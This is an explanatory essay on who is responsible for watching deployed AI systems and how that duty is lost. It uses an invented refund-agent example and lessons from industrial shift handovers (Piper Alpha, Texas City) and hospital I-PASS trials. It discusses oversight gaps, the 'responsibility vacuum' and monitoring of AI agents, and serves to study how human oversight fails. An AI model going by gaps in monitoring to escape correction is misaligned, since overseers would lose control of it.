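# How responsibility for watching deployed AI is assigned and lost

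## What it means to be responsible for watching a deployed AI system

*Monitoring* an AI system means having people or software observe what it does after it goes into use. *Oversight* is monitoring together with the power to correct, pause or stop the system. Both matter because testing before release cannot show everything that will happen in use. The same system can respond differently to the same request, and real users do things that no tester thought of. Someone therefore has to keep watching after release, and it is often hard to find out who is responsible for doing so.

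In an invented example, a furniture shop buys an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions) to handle refund requests. The shop's IT team installs it and the customer service team uses it. For the first few months, the engineer who installed it reads through its decisions on Friday afternoons, though nobody asked her to. In March she moves to another job, and her successor gets the passwords and a list of systems but isn't told about the Friday reviews. In May a supplier changes its product codes, and the agent starts turning down valid claims for broken chairs. The service staff notice some odd refusals but assume IT knows, while IT sees a system running without errors. The shop learns about the fault only when a customer the agent has refused twice complains in public.

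The company that built the agent is its *developer*. The shop is its *deployer*, the organisation that puts it to use, and sometimes one company is both. An *owner* is the person or team an organisation names as accountable for a system in use, and the shop never named one. It did have a *watcher*, whoever observes the system, whether or not anyone assigned them. In March a *handoff* failed. A handoff passes information and responsibility from one person or team to another, and at a change of shift it is called a *shift handover*. From then on the shop had an *oversight gap*, a period or a kind of behaviour for which nobody is both watching and able to act.

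### Duty, information, authority and blame

When we ask who was "responsible" for the chairs, we mix up four things: the duty to watch, which exists before anything goes wrong; the information needed to notice a fault; the authority to act on it; and the blame afterwards. One person can hold all four. In the shop, the engineer had the information and the authority but not the duty, the service staff had the complaints but no authority, and whoever runs IT will probably get the blame. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for how the system behaves and for whether anyone watched it, so it connects the duty to watch with the blame.

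*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, divides the concept differently, into role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. Role responsibility is roughly the duty to watch, and the moral and legal kinds mostly concern blame. Information and authority are better thought of as preconditions for holding someone responsible. *Computer Says No* (2021), which deals with caseworkers whose employers give them algorithmic decision tools, makes this a rule that responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making, so a caseworker who can neither question nor change the tool can't be held responsible for its output.

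*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a usable test of whether a person has enough control. The person needs the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant state of the system, tools to change that state, and time to intervene, which is easy to forget.

The value of information is also easy to overestimate. A team with a dashboard may get many alarms and have little idea what they mean, a problem that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports for badly calibrated monitoring tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies of AI in clinical use, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it came with a way to make corrections and people who could interpret the signal.

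### Who might be watching

Five parties could be responsible for watching a deployed AI system. The developer can see the model's behaviour across many customers but usually sees little of what happens inside any one of them. The deployer knows what the system is for. The operator runs or supervises the system from day to day and is closest to it. The user sees only their own case. Outsiders (journalists, researchers, auditors, regulators) see what reaches the public.

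*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that the main regulations and standards make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy an AI system primarily responsible for monitoring it, but that effective monitoring also depends on users, outside auditors, researchers and bodies that track incidents. These other groups may well be the ones who notice a fault. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) classified how 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 came to light, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Internal monitoring caught 24, or 5 percent. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

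That 5 percent is almost certainly too low as an estimate for all faults, because problems that a company catches and fixes quickly rarely end up in a public database, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The figure also measures who noticed a fault, not who had the duty to look for it. Still, it fits the furniture shop example fairly well.

### How the duty to watch goes missing

Responsibility for watching a system can be lost in a handoff, as happened in March. Staff turnover is the obvious cause, but control can also move without any change in staff. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) gives the example of a firm that sells AI for auditing and lets another company's software run the workflow around it. The review comments, approvals and exceptions that the firm would need to spot a wrong conclusion are now in the other company's workspace, though no contract has changed and clients can still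 blame the firm for the error.

When several people share the duty of watching an AI system, each can end up doing less. Psychologists distinguish two such tendencies, and laboratory experiments on shared watch have examined both. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of each person to feel less bound to act when others could act too. *Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Both can easily arise with a deployed AI system, because model developers, data engineers, deployment teams, outside providers and users may all share responsibility for watching it. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Some placed the duty of care with the radiologist, and some divided responsibility between radiologist and vendor.

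Or an organisation can give the duty to someone who cannot carry it out. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, work this out for software teams whose AI agents write code that a human must approve. They say a responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when D has taken effect and no one has both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. In symbols:

Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

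where E ranges over every person or body involved. Let G be the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval and H the rate at which a person can properly check them. While G stays at or below H, the reviewer can understand what they sign. Suppose a proper check takes half an hour, so that a reviewer manages 16 in an eight-hour day, and the agents submit 200. That leaves under two and a half minutes each. The reviewer starts approving whatever has passed the automated tests, and the records look exactly the same as before. If something later breaks, the reviewer points to the tests, and the tests lead back to the agent's own report that it had finished.

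The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated tests makes the vacuum worse because reviewers rely on them more. That claim seems less secure, since they argue for it but give no data. It could still hold, because they are concerned with who can answer for a change, and a team with extra tests could catch more bugs while understanding less of what it ships.

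The term "responsibility vacuum" has been used loosely. *Computer Says No* uses it for what may arise when an organisation neglects to assign responsibilities at all, which is a different failure from assigning them to an overloaded reviewer.

### Responsibility drift

The duty to watch a deployed AI system may shift to the person or team closest to it without anyone deciding that it should. This shift is called *responsibility drift*, and it is only a hypothesis.

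To test the drift hypothesis, researchers would follow a set of deployed systems for a year or two and periodically record who the named owner is and who is actually watching. If drift is real, the watching should shift towards operators and users, especially after staff changes, without a memo or meeting to explain it. The hypothesis fails if named owners mostly keep watching, if the duty mostly moves because somebody decided it should, or if the watching stops. The furniture shop is a difficult case for the hypothesis because the service team was nearest after March, but neither they nor anyone else took over the watching.

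No published study appears to measure drift directly. The closest is probably *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), which reports interviews with 21 people working on medical AI. Participants were often unsure who should do the monitoring and named someone else. One legal expert worried about loading the job onto doctors, and compared it to a soccer team that sends everybody off the field except the goalie. That sounds like drift, but another participant described what sounds like plain neglect, a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. Interviews held at one point in time cannot show a duty moving, and Owens and colleagues call for studies that follow systems after deployment.

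The related claim that blame moves to the nearest person has more support. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the frontline clinician or the safety driver is often the easiest party to sue after an accident, but not the most culpable. Such a person is usually called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly complains that responsibility "has followed proximity rather than control" when companies blame an incident on whichever engineer was on call.

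These works are at most weak evidence of drift. They describe what happens after an accident, when a person can take the blame for failing to watch a system that nobody told them to watch.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the survey *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The team first drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers. Three virtual workshops followed in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. The survey gives the total as "over 250 participants", but these figures add up to 216. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents and are only near-verbatim.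 Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers.

Attendees' open questions included "Who is responsible for monitoring?" and who has the job of remedying incidents. They also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", which concerns the split between knowing about a problem and having the authority to act on it. One attendee wanted to know how to reduce the burden on end users, who otherwise have to work out for themselves whether the model is behaving. Another was unclear about the plan for responding to an anomaly.

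This is decent evidence that well-informed people do not know the answer, even though some rules, in banking and EU law for instance, now name a watcher in writing. It does not show how many organisations have no one responsible for monitoring, because NIST collected views rather than counting organisations. The two smaller workshops were also invitation-only, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring problems tend to report such problems.

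The attendees' questions can be made specific enough to apply to a single case: who had the job of watching, who did watch, who could act, and how the duty passed from one person to the next. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a questionnaire for an organisation's leaders that partly overlaps with these questions. It covers who monitors the system, how the leaders make sure someone is accountable for that, and what would cause them to shut it down. At the furniture shop, nobody had the job of watching. The engineer watched until March, and after that only the customers did. The IT team could act, but the duty of watching did not pass from one person to the next.

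### High-reliability organisations, and how far AI resembles them

Most of the close study of these questions comes from outside AI. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a sufficiently complex system. Partly in reply, a group of researchers looked for *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous and complicated work for years with very few serious accidents. The founders of this research recall in *Organizing for Reliability* that they started with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described the carriers' flight operations in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

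Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises research on high-reliability organisations as five habits. These organisations worry constantly about failure, resist simple explanations, practise improvising, keep a small group of people who know at every moment what the system is doing, and let any member raise an alarm and halt operations. The last two habits mean that the people who know what the system is doing can also stop it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that these organisations spread safety duties widely while keeping it clear who answers for each decision. People can therefore share the job of watching a system without weakening it, although Kroll and colleagues also warn that overlapping duties bring coordination risks.

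The argument for applying this to AI is that much of it concerns people. An engineer's unwritten Friday habit would be lost in the same way at a chemical plant. Kroll and colleagues also cite a precedent in the technology industry, site reliability engineering, which is the discipline of keeping large internet services running. Its practitioners agree in advance how much failure is tolerable and delay new features when a service exceeds the limit.

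Their example also shows where the comparison is weak. Downtime and lost data are easy to recognise, but a wrong answer from an AI system often isn't. The agent in the furniture shop was working by every measure IT had. Rao and colleagues list missing baselines, too few reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and disagreement over what "AI incident" covers.

An AI agent can also work too fast for a person to oversee each action. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If the person it works for reviews every message, she loses the benefit of delegating the work, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may notice harm too late. They propose that she set rules and conditions for escalation beforehand and inspect the results afterwards, so that much of the oversight happens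 before or after the agent acts.

Dietterich gives the stricter advice that AI should not be deployed where the surrounding organisation cannot reach high reliability. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Staff at an event could plausibly check every alarm by hand, but an officer wearing a camera with the same software could not do so while facing someone who may be armed.

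The original research also has a weakness. It studied organisations chosen for their good records, and a good record does not show which habits produced it. Accident investigations help because they show what happened when a particular habit was missing. Their lessons about how people pass on information and rely on colleagues should transfer to AI fairly well, but those about alarms and checklists will transfer less well, because somebody has to know what a fault looks like before they can write the checklist.

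## Shift handovers at Piper Alpha and Texas City

When the engineer in the furniture shop changed jobs, she took her knowledge of the refund agent with her. Industrial plants face the same problem every 8 or 12 hours, when one shift goes home and another takes over a process that is still running. In 1983 the Sellafield nuclear site in England discharged highly radioactive liquid into the sea because of a communication failure between shifts. *Shift handover*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mentions Sellafield among many such accidents, most of which involved planned maintenance. It divides a good handover into three parts: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff check that information as they take over.

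### Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum in the North Sea more than 100 miles from Aberdeen, exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988. The disaster killed 167 people, 165 of the 226 on board and two rescuers. The fire destroyed nearly all the physical evidence, so the public inquiry under Lord Cullen relied heavily on eyewitnesses, and its account of the first explosion is only the most likely one. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes that account.

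The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a liquid mix of light hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. One pump normally ran while the other stood by. On 6 July pump B was running and pump A was out of service for maintenance. Fitters had also removed pump A's relief valve, which protects the pump from excess pressure, for testing. They closed the open pipe with a blank metal disc and probably tightened the bolts only by hand.

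In other summers, Occidental would have shut the platform down for three to six weeks to do this sort of work. In 1988, demand for oil was too high for the company to consider a shutdown, according to Rae, a speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon*. The crew therefore tested the valves during production.

Platforms track such jobs with a *permit-to-work* system. Maintenance staff need a written permit before they start, and all permits come from one central point so that whoever issues them can see when two jobs conflict. If a job is unfinished at the end of a shift, the supervisor suspends its permit and returns it to the operators. Pump A had two permits that day, one for work on the pump and one for the valve, with no cross-reference between them.

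The day shift ended at 18:00 with the valve still off. No crane was free to lift it back, and the maintenance team decided to finish in the morning instead of working overtime. The supervisor took the valve permit to the control room, where the procedure required him to hand it to the responsible operator in person. According to *Piper Alpha*, on the website Human Factors 101, he found the operators and their supervisors deep in conversation, so he wrote "SUSP", for "suspended", on the permit and left it on the desk. The day operators told the night shift about the work on the pump but did not mention the valve, and nobody had entered it in the control room or maintenance logs.

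At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. Without either pump the crew would have had to stop the gas compressors and burn off the gas, so they badly wanted pump A back. They looked through the permits and found the one for pump A. The job it covered had barely begun, if at all, and the pump seemed to be in working order and just switched off.

The night shift did not find the valve permit, and it is not certain where it was. The Center for Chemical Process Safety thinks it likely that one permit was in the control room and the other in the Safety Office. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety*, the pumps and their relief valves were in different parts of the platform, and a person standing at pump A could not readily see the blank disc. The night shift started the pump, and gas leaked out around the disc and ignited at about 22:00.

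The control room operators on watch that evening had full authority over the pump but lacked one fact. The people who knew it had gone off shift at 18:00 and were probably still aboard, since crews live on the platform. The duty to watch had passed smoothly to the next shift without the information needed to carry it out.

The neighbouring platforms shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, and oil and gas from those lines kept feeding the fire. Their managers had the authority to shut down and knew that something was wrong, though not how bad it was. They assumed that somebody would tell them to shut down if they needed to, but the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, and they took between 30 and 60 minutes to stop. On Piper Alpha itself, 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters while they too waited for instructions.

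### Who was watching the permits

The lead safety operator had the job of monitoring the permit system, kept an eye on it and reported no problems. Occidental's managers never checked for themselves. Because they heard of no problems, they believed they "knew that things were going all right". In fact, supervisors often left permits on the control room desk, and operators often signed off jobs without going to look at them. Signatures and gas test results were often missing. Handovers were also poor. The Center for Chemical Process Safety quotes a staff member who described being surprised to discover some of the work under way.

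The managers had also received warnings. A senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters earlier that year, and the company had pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death that a permit failure had helped cause. The minister who presented Cullen's report to the House of Commons said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990). Cullen also found that Occidental had not trained people well enough to run the permit system (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

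This history affects how much blame the 18:00 handover deserves. Leaving a permit on a desk was ordinary behaviour on Piper Alpha, and on most nights it did no harm. It led to disaster only because pump B broke down before the fitters came back in the morning. An organisation that judges its handovers by whether anything has gone wrong will therefore conclude almost every day that they are sound. Mentioning the valve at the handover would very probably have kept pump A switched off. So would a cross-reference on the pump's permit, even if the day shift forgot to mention the valve.

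### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit after a shutdown overfilled one of its distillation towers with flammable liquid until three emergency relief valves opened, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board blamed failings at every level of BP.

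The start-up was split between two shifts, which was unusual. One crew began filling the tower and stopped, and the day shift resumed the job. BP had no policy on communication between shifts and no handover requirements, according to the trade magazine Reliable Plant in its report on the Board's findings. The day shift's board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, believed he had been told not to send liquid from the bottom of the tower to the storage tanks, which were nearly full. That instruction had come by phone and was not in the log book or the start-up procedure. He kept the drain valve closed, so liquid went into the tower and none came out. The operators outside understood the routing differently, and one of them manually opened a valve that the board operator had closed.

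The board operator's instruments were also wrong. By late morning the liquid stood at about 30 metres, fifteen times its normal level, while the gauge showed 2.64 metres and falling. A high-level alarm had sounded in the early hours, before the day shift took over. If the night crew had properly reported that alarm and how much liquid they had already added, the board operator might have had a reason to doubt the gauge.

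The board operator had been relying on an experienced supervisor, who left the plant that morning because of a family emergency. Site rules called for a replacement, but nobody arranged one, so the operator ran the start-up alone while also minding other units. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* says that supervisors were away from the unit during shift relief and key stages of the start-up, and that there was "a lack of clarity around who was supervising the startup".

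This looks a lot like responsibility drift compressed into a few hours. Nobody decided that the board operator should supervise the start-up; he was the nearest person to it after the supervisor left. But he had neither the supervisor's experience nor the time, and it is not clear that he knew the job was now his. If he didn't, the duty had not moved to him and nobody held it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a duty has moved to someone or is held by nobody, which is one reason drift will be difficult to measure.

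Texas City also had a paperwork failure that Piper Alpha did not. Human Factors 101's *BP Texas City*, drawing on the Board's report, recounts that a supervisor was told of a faulty control valve and then signed start-up documents stating that all the control valves had been tested and worked. A false entry like this is worse than a missing one, which the next shift might ask about, because it leads them to believe the check has already been done.

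The handover probably mattered less at Texas City than on Piper Alpha, because so much else had failed. Even a well-briefed operator would have been working alone with a gauge that showed the wrong level.

### How four control rooms hand over

Accident reports describe handovers that went wrong. For *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) went back to field notes from four earlier projects to find out what people do in ordinary handovers. The notes covered 422 hours of observation at space shuttle mission control in Houston, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre in the United States and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. The team listed 21 strategies, partly from earlier research at mission control and partly by comparing medical handovers with others. Each original observer then searched their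 own notes for evidence of every strategy, and a second person who knew the setting checked the result.

Staff used 19 of the 21 in at least one setting, counting those they used only when they thought it necessary. Every handoff the observers saw was a face-to-face conversation. It took one to five minutes at the ambulance centre, five to ten on the railway, about ten at mission control and up to fifteen in the nuclear plants. The incoming person asked questions and raised topics, which gave the pair a second chance to remember something the outgoing person had left out.

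Some experimental evidence supports spoken handovers. In a laboratory task that imitated an industrial shift change, 50 participants made significantly fewer errors when they received the information face to face, on video or as an audio recording than when they had only written notes. They liked the face-to-face version best. But a recording can't answer questions, so at least some of the gain must come from hearing an explanation. The permit on the Piper Alpha desk recorded that pump A was not ready to run, but only someone who picked it up and read it would have seen the warning.

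**Reading back**, in which the listener repeats what they have just heard and the speaker corrects any mistake, was one of the two strategies that nobody observed anywhere. This is odd, given how often people recommend it. The observers could have missed it, since they had taken their notes for other purposes, but Patterson and colleagues picked strategies that are fairly easy to see. Perhaps people used questions instead, since some of those at mission control were asked to confirm that the listener had understood. Reading back would have suited the phone call at Texas City, but it would not have helped at Piper Alpha, where no one had told the night shift the fact they needed.

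The other missing strategy was going through the information in the same order every time. This is more useful for preventing omissions, and structured checklists are now the most common handover tool in high-risk industries. *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* (Doyle, 2019) begins with standardised protocols of this kind, and hospitals have since tested structured handoffs in trials.

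**Reviewing the record before taking over** was routine. Incoming staff at mission control, in the nuclear plants and on the railway read the recent log entries before the handover conversation, while ambulance dispatchers looked through theirs afterwards for unusual incidents. Nuclear operators also "walk the board", going along the control panels to check the displays and alarms. Reviewing the record first lets incoming staff form their own picture and ask about anything that doesn't match it. This only works if the record is accurate and complete. It would have failed on Piper Alpha, where the logs had no entry about the valve, and at Texas City, where incoming staff would have found the same false level.

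All four places marked the moment of transfer physically. In the nuclear plants and both dispatch centres, the incoming person took over the seat at the desk, and at mission control they took over answering the audio channels. The outgoing person remained responsible until the briefing was finished, and people took this seriously. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in your headphones before the other person had handed over.

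Staff also delayed handovers, routinely to finish short jobs. In one exceptional case at mission control, the outgoing controller stayed on for several hours because nobody had yet worked out what was wrong with one of the shuttle's power units. Mission control scheduled a further hour for the outgoing and incoming controllers to work side by side, so that the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings as they arose. Controllers passed on opinions as well as facts. One told his successor that a leaking power unit should be off during re-entry, which prepared the successor to argue for this if someone reopened the decision.

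Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether these strategies prevent errors. They also chose workplaces where failure has very serious consequences, so their study has much the same weakness as the research on high-reliability organisations. It records what careful people do, and some of that may be habit. The case for the strategies rests mostly on how well they match the known failures, and the match is good for explicit transfer but poor for reading back.

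Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield*, reviewed the research after a 2005 explosion at an English fuel depot and concluded that the gap lay in applying what was already known. Their list of handovers that need extra care includes those where maintenance continues across the shift change and those where a safety system is out of action, and both conditions applied at Piper Alpha. Even at a nuclear site with well-organised handovers, they found that staff did not single out the risky ones.

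### What a fresh observer catches

A handover can also repair a mistake. Someone who has watched a plant all day may have settled on a wrong explanation in the first hour and interpreted everything since to fit it, which psychologists call a *fixation error*. The person taking over has not committed to that explanation, and earlier research cited by Patterson and colleagues found that a fresh perspective makes people better at detecting fixation errors. In 16 handoffs between mechanical systems staff at mission control, observers counted 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" The count does not show how many errors those questions exposed.

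However, an incoming operator does not always bring a fresh view. On a 12-hour pattern, the same two people often hand the plant back and forth. Wilkinson and Lardner see an advantage in this, since the pair build up a shared understanding, but they warn that a mistake can persist in it. An operator who briefs a colleague wrongly in the evening may get the same wrong account back in the morning. Offshore workers returning from two or three weeks' leave bring no stale assumptions, but they know very little about what has happened since they left.

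Air traffic control should be a good setting for measuring how handovers affect errors, because controllers change over about every hour and a half. Errors there reportedly come disproportionately soon after a change, as they do in hospitals and maintenance. But the first 15 minutes are a sixth of a 90-minute stint, so about 17 percent of errors would fall in them if errors were spread evenly. Only an excess over that figure would be evidence against the handover, and part of the excess might have another cause, such as controllers tending to change over when traffic is building up. Some excess would still be unsurprising, because the incoming controller has a lot to absorb while the aircraft keep moving. One British analysis that Wilkinson and Lardner describe identified 16 separate things a controller must know to keep track of the situation.

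### What a handover must carry

The incoming person needs to know the state of the system, what work is unfinished, and who now holds the duty to watch it.

Displays can show an incoming shift much of the system's current state. Ambulance dispatchers in Toronto don't normally tell each other where the vehicles are, because a map on the screen shows them. They talk about the vehicles that the map has in the wrong place and about things it can't show, like a broken stretcher. That is a sensible use of a two-minute handover, and the Texas City crew most needed this kind of information, because their gauge was wrong.

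Unfinished work is harder to hand over because it often doesn't show on any display. Pump A looked the same to anyone standing next to it whether or not its relief valve was in place. HSE recommends planning maintenance to finish within one shift, which avoids the problem, but work on a deployed AI system often can't be planned that way. The Friday reviews at the furniture shop had no end date, and nothing in the list of systems the engineer left indicated that they existed. A live software incident is easier to hand over because everyone at least knows it is happening.

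People notice when a chair in a control room is empty, but nobody has to sit in a particular place to watch a refund agent, so an absence is easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with hospital nurses, who move around a ward. They suggested that the outgoing nurse hand over a phone, a pager or a card representing the patients, ideally one that everyone on the ward could see. For an AI system, the equivalent might be the phone that receives its alerts, or a name on a page that service staff can look up when refusals start to seem odd. Whoever holds the duty would have to hand it over in a conversation, because their name can stay on the page long after they have moved to another job.

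## Patient handoffs in hospitals and the trials that changed them

Hospitals have tested whether better handoffs prevent errors, which the control-room study did not do. Doctors hand over many patients every day, and hospitals record which patients die, have complications or return to the hospital. Researchers can therefore change the handoff and measure whether fewer patients are harmed.

Doctors worry most about the evening handoff. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the night doctor covers more patients, has never met most of them, and has fewer senior colleagues to ask.

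### The five items of I-PASS

I-PASS is a list of five items, one for each letter, that doctors cover in a fixed order when handing off a patient, together with training to get them to use it. Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created it at Boston Children's Hospital. In the invented handoff below, a day doctor tells a night doctor about a child called Maya.

| Item | What it covers | What the doctors say |
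|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is, in a few words | "Maya is improving, but she could still get worse tonight." |
| Patient summary | Why she came in, what has happened since, and the plan | "She's seven and came in this morning with an asthma attack. She's on steroids, and she now needs her inhaler every three hours instead of every hour. She came off oxygen at four." |
| Action list | Jobs for the next shift | "Check her potassium result at nine, and listen to her chest at ten." |
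| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | "If her oxygen level drops below 92 percent, put her back on oxygen and call the senior doctor." |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | "Asthma, better, but could turn. Potassium at nine, chest at ten, and below 92 I restart oxygen and call. Has she ever been in intensive care with this?" |

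Maya was in intensive care last winter, and the day doctor had forgotten to mention it. The question brought this out, which repeating the plan would not have done. The fifth item combines reading back, which nobody observed in the four control rooms, with the questions that people there asked all the time.

Illness severity comes first so that a doctor with dozens of patients knows whom to see first. The contingency plan lets the doctor who knows Maya best decide in the afternoon what should be done if a problem arises at night. A good plan has an "if" and a "then", so "Keep an eye on her breathing" gives the night doctor very little to act on.

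### Nine hospitals, before and after

Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, none of which already had a standard handoff (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year.

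The mnemonic was a small part of the programme. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, attended a two-hour workshop and did an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched real handoffs and gave feedback. The programme also had posters and a logo. Every patient needed both a spoken and a written handoff.

The study covered 10,740 admissions, 5,516 before the change and 5,224 after. Five days a week, a research nurse at each hospital looked for errors in all the ward's records and orders, in incident reports, and in what nurses and residents said had gone wrong. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it happened before or after the change. An error that harmed the patient counted as a *preventable adverse event*.

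| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Adverse events nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable adverse events by 30 percent, or about one fewer harmful error for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, fell only slightly, and that fall could easily be due to chance.

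The before-and-after design is a weakness because no hospital kept its old handoffs over the same months for comparison. Any other improvement in the meantime, such as new software or a stricter department head, would look like an effect of I-PASS. The nurses who collected the reports also knew which period they were in and might have searched less hard after I-PASS was introduced.

The hospitals in the study by Starmer and colleagues started in three staggered waves, so a single outside event is a poor explanation for the results. If the nurses had simply become less thorough in looking for adverse events, the number of unpreventable ones should have fallen too, but it barely changed.

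Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, and it is hard to see how a better handoff could eliminate them. More than a third of the total decrease was in a category that combined "other" errors with those that had several causes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from changes in how people recorded or sorted errors. The two doctors who classified the errors agreed only about 70 percent of the time before they discussed their differences.

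Three of the nine hospitals also had no significant fall in errors, although handoffs improved at all nine. At the one with the most admissions, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. Better handoffs were evidently not enough to reduce errors at these three hospitals, and nobody knows why. It is also unclear which part of the programme reduced errors at the other six, because each hospital introduced all of it at once.

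### Later tests of I-PASS

The larger follow-up took I-PASS beyond children's wards. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, that introduced it between 2015 and 2017 with coaching from outside mentors. Most of the wards were in internal medicine or paediatrics. The share of spoken handoffs observed by senior doctors in which all five items were usually or always covered rose from 20 percent at the start to 66 percent six months to a year after the launch. For written handoffs, the share rose from 10 to 74 percent.

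Harm from handoffs fell by 47 percent. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 for each year a resident spent on the ward, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. This result isn't directly comparable with the 30 percent fall in the earlier nine-hospital study, in which nurses searched the records for harm from any error. In the later study, residents filled in a survey about patients harmed by a bad handoff, and residents who have just spent months being coached in handoffs may well be less likely to blame one. Harvard Medical School's account, *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events*, doesn't distinguish harm from handoffs from other harm, and reports that adverse medical events in general fell by nearly half.

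Only 58.6 percent of the surveys came back, and 245 of the 1,942 returned were from the baseline period. Again there were no comparison hospitals, and the 32 hospitals were volunteers chosen from 80 applicants. The 47 percent figure is therefore less certain than it looks. Six of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in handoffs, but they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no part in the company, so the shareholdings are no obvious reason to discard the result.

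A randomised trial provides the comparison group that before-and-after studies lack. In *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (2018), eight intensive care units switched to a standard handoff in random order, so during the trial some had switched while others had not. Clinicians felt better prepared for their shifts after the switch, but patients did not leave sooner, spend less time on a ventilator or need a breathing tube put back less often. These measures can miss errors, since a forgotten blood test rarely adds a day to a patient's stay. Still, the evidence that standard handoffs reduce errors comes mainly from before-and-after studies.

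Results were similar in orthopaedic surgery. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine items improved and that doctors still followed the format 18 months later. Readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

Recent work mostly tests I-PASS in new settings. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) tried it with experienced hospital doctors, because most of the evidence comes from residents. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026) found improvement in every item at a Sudanese teaching hospital short of supplies and reliable data. *When teamwork is not enough* (2026) cautions that a standard format may achieve little where the team and the organisation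 don't support its use. This might be what happened at the three hospitals where errors did not fall.

### Two studies of anaesthetists

The I-PASS studies test whether a better handoff helps, while studies of anaesthetists test whether changing the person does harm at all. An anaesthetist watches one unconscious patient for hours, adjusting drugs and breathing, and sometimes hands over to a colleague before the operation ends.

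Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. They used the replacement anaesthetist's billing code to identify complete handovers, in which the first anaesthetist does not return. Of the patients with a complete handover, 44 percent died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 percent of the others.

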